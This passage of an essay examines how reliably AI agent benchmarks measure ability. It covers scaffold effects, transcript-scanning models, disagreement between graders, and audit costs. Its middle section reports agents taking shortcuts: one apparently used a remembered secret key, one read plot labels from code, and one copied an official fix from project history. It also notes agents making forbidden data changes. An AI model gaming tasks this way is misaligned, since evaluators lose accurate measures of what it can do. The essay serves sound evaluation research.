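| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
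| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by at most 5. The paper counts six reversals in the order of two models, out of nine possible. Two of the six depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold, a difference of one attempt in 200. The design also favours a large scaffold effect, because the researchers chose models with similar coding scores but scaffolds that ranged from one with no retries to one that checks its work at every step.

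A team that can't run such a grid can still publish its scaffold's settings. The same paper provides a disclosure form that includes the tools, context limits, retry rules and permissions.

### Faults that trivial baselines can't reveal

No-op agents, random agents and fixed replies can't show that a model remembers a benchmark from training, because they have no such memory themselves. They also rarely find shortcuts that take skill, and since they don't do correct work, they can't show that a grader rejects correct work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three problems.

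In a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a web application with a secret key that it hadn't looked up. The key is built into the application's public source code, so the model probably remembered it. The human reviewer wasn't sure whether this was a flaw, since a human expert might use public knowledge the same way.

In one task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the agent must run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting code without running the scripts. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including an explanatory comment. A random agent would almost never do either, so its low score is no evidence that such shortcuts are absent. As agents improve, they may find more shortcuts, so evaluators have to repeat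 blinded runs with new models.

CORE-Bench also marks some correct answers wrong. If the key says that a line is "blue", an agent that answers "light blue" fails. Some questions don't specify how many significant digits to give. The reference solution can't reveal this problem because its answers are already in the expected format.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can find many of these faults by reading agents' transcripts, but a run may use 100 million tokens or more per task. Mohl and colleagues therefore tested language models as scanners that search transcripts for four kinds of flaw. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts and ran them on another set from five benchmarks. Human reviewers then checked a sample of the results from the second set.

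| Flaw | Flawed transcripts that GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4's flags that were right | Flawed transcripts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught | Claude's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within the agent's reach | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Success possible by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. The reviewers confirmed only ten transcripts with broken tools, so the interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. They could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Some false alarms came from missing context. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged the customer's messages in τ²-bench as leaked information, although talking with the customer is part of the task.

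The scanners are useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. It takes more to conclude that a benchmark is nearly free of a flaw. If a share $v$ of transcripts contains the flaw and a reader catches a share $s$ of those, the chance that all $n$ transcripts look clean is

$$(1 - vs)^n$$

Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a flaw that affects 5% of transcripts. A person who catches 80% of cases has to read about 75 transcripts without finding the flaw. If the flaw were that common, this would happen less than 5% of the time. A scanner that catches half of cases needs about 120 transcripts, and one that catches 25%, as GPT-5.4 did for unclear answer formats, needs about 240. These numbers assume that transcripts are independent, so several runs of the same task count for less.

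Flaws affect real runs much more often on some benchmarks than on others. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* reports audits of transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks. On five, the auditors found no flaw that affected a score. On Frontier Science, they found such a flaw in 67% of 494 passing runs, with similar rates for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Some of the other audits covered only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

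*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that audited 168 benchmarks. The system found more problems when it could read transcripts as well as the benchmark's files. The files are still necessary, because a transcript may contain no sign of a fault in the grader.

### When graders disagree

A company that deploys a customer-service agent usually has no answer key, so it may have a language model judge the transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether such a judge gives the same verdicts as a benchmark's own grader. The test used 2,160 runs of two GPT-4.1 models on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

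The judge agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of runs. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them, so randomness doesn't explain the disagreement. By Im's counts, the grader passed 53.4% of the runs and the judge passed about 96%. A null model that passed every run would therefore have agreed with the grader 53.4% of the time, almost as often as the judge did, and with itself 100% of the time.

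To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict, then settled their disagreements. With the sample weighted to represent all the runs, the benchmark's grader matched their labels for task correctness 81.8% of the time and the judge 58.4%. Almost all the judge's errors were false passes. The benchmark's grader wrongly failed 11.2% of runs and wrongly passed 7.0%. It failed 9 of the 55 runs that Im and the colleague considered correct in every respect.

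Im also tried a rule that uses no model and compares whether the task calls for a database change with whether the agent made one. The rule matched the labels for task correctness 76.6% of the time. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched them 73.7% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change it should have withheld. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, Sol passed six, and the rule caught every one. But Im's definition of these 11 cases includes the same comparison the rule makes, so the rule couldn't have missed any. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators found any wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of these. It mostly missed cases where the agent made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time. The rule would also pass a no-op agent on every refusal task.

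Sol became much stricter when given the airline's or shop's policy. It then caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. An evaluator who tested it only on bad runs would have missed those 40 errors.

None of the four graders in the main comparison judged policy compliance better than a constant answer. Always answering "compliant" matched the labels 68.8% of the time, while the graders scored between 59.5% and 67.2%. The labels may be part of the problem, because the annotators often disagreed about compliance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.31). An evaluation report that relies on a judge should therefore include the judge's agreement with human annotators, the annotators' agreement with each other, and the score for always giving the same verdict.

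### Do the checks cost too much?

The first checks in the table take little time or money. The audit behind the validity card runs in seconds and makes no model calls. Connecting each of its three benchmarks took 111 to 196 lines of code, plus about 1,000 lines that they share. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models can audit 50 complex tasks for under $15, although experts still have to check the findings.

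People's time can be a larger expense. Mohl and colleagues calculate that estimating a scanner's catch rate to within about 8.5 percentage points takes roughly 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten is flawed, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

The objection is strongest for checks that need complete runs of a leading model. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark of scientific database work, attributes the lack of confidence intervals in SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and other influential benchmarks to running costs. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $163 for 50 SWE-bench tasks, so running each combination of two models and two scaffolds once would cost about $650. A small team could reasonably stop after the third check, mark the others as not probed, and claim only that its model and scaffold together achieved the score.

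### Can a published baseline become a target?

Another objection is that publishing a baseline shows developers how to raise their scores without improving their agents. This is a weak reason to keep a no-op baseline secret, because anyone can run a no-op agent. A developer could raise an agent's score on τ-bench's refusal tasks by training it to refuse more often, but the agent would then do worse on tasks that require action. Reporting separate pass rates for the two groups of tasks would show both the gain and the loss.

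A working exploit is more dangerous, since anyone with the code can submit it. Evaluators can publish its score and the type of flaw immediately, then release the code after the maintainers fix the grader. The delay gives limited protection, because a capable agent may find the same flaw on its own.

Benchmark makers can also fit their tasks to a baseline. After Fernandez and colleagues repaired CogArena's tests for human response patterns, their random agent passed each test in fewer than half of its sessions. That is an improvement, but they had changed the tests in response to this same agent, so another simple script might still pass. A fairer test would keep one baseline out of development and run it only on the finished benchmark, for the same reason that developers keep some tasks unseen.

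### How many evaluations include baselines?

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Six included results for a non-AI baseline, which was human in every case, and one included results for a trivial agent. Human scores help show what a good result looks like, but not how high an agent can score without the tested ability. Of the ten benchmarks, only MLE-bench reported statistical significance.

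Those benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Several newer ones, including *Anchor*, *CFAgentBench*, *Navital Gym* and CogArena, publish a floor, but there seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

Scaffolds are also tested unevenly across benchmarks. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), each of the nine benchmarks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for two or three scaffolds. But 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the leaderboard can't show whether their advantages carry over to other tasks.

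*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 39% of teams building agents for real use compare their agent with existing software or with people doing the same job. Another 26% said no meaningful baseline exists. The old process often mixes people, documents and several programs, which makes comparison difficult. One human-resources agent, for example, replaced part of such a process. In the survey's more detailed case studies, 75% of teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions.
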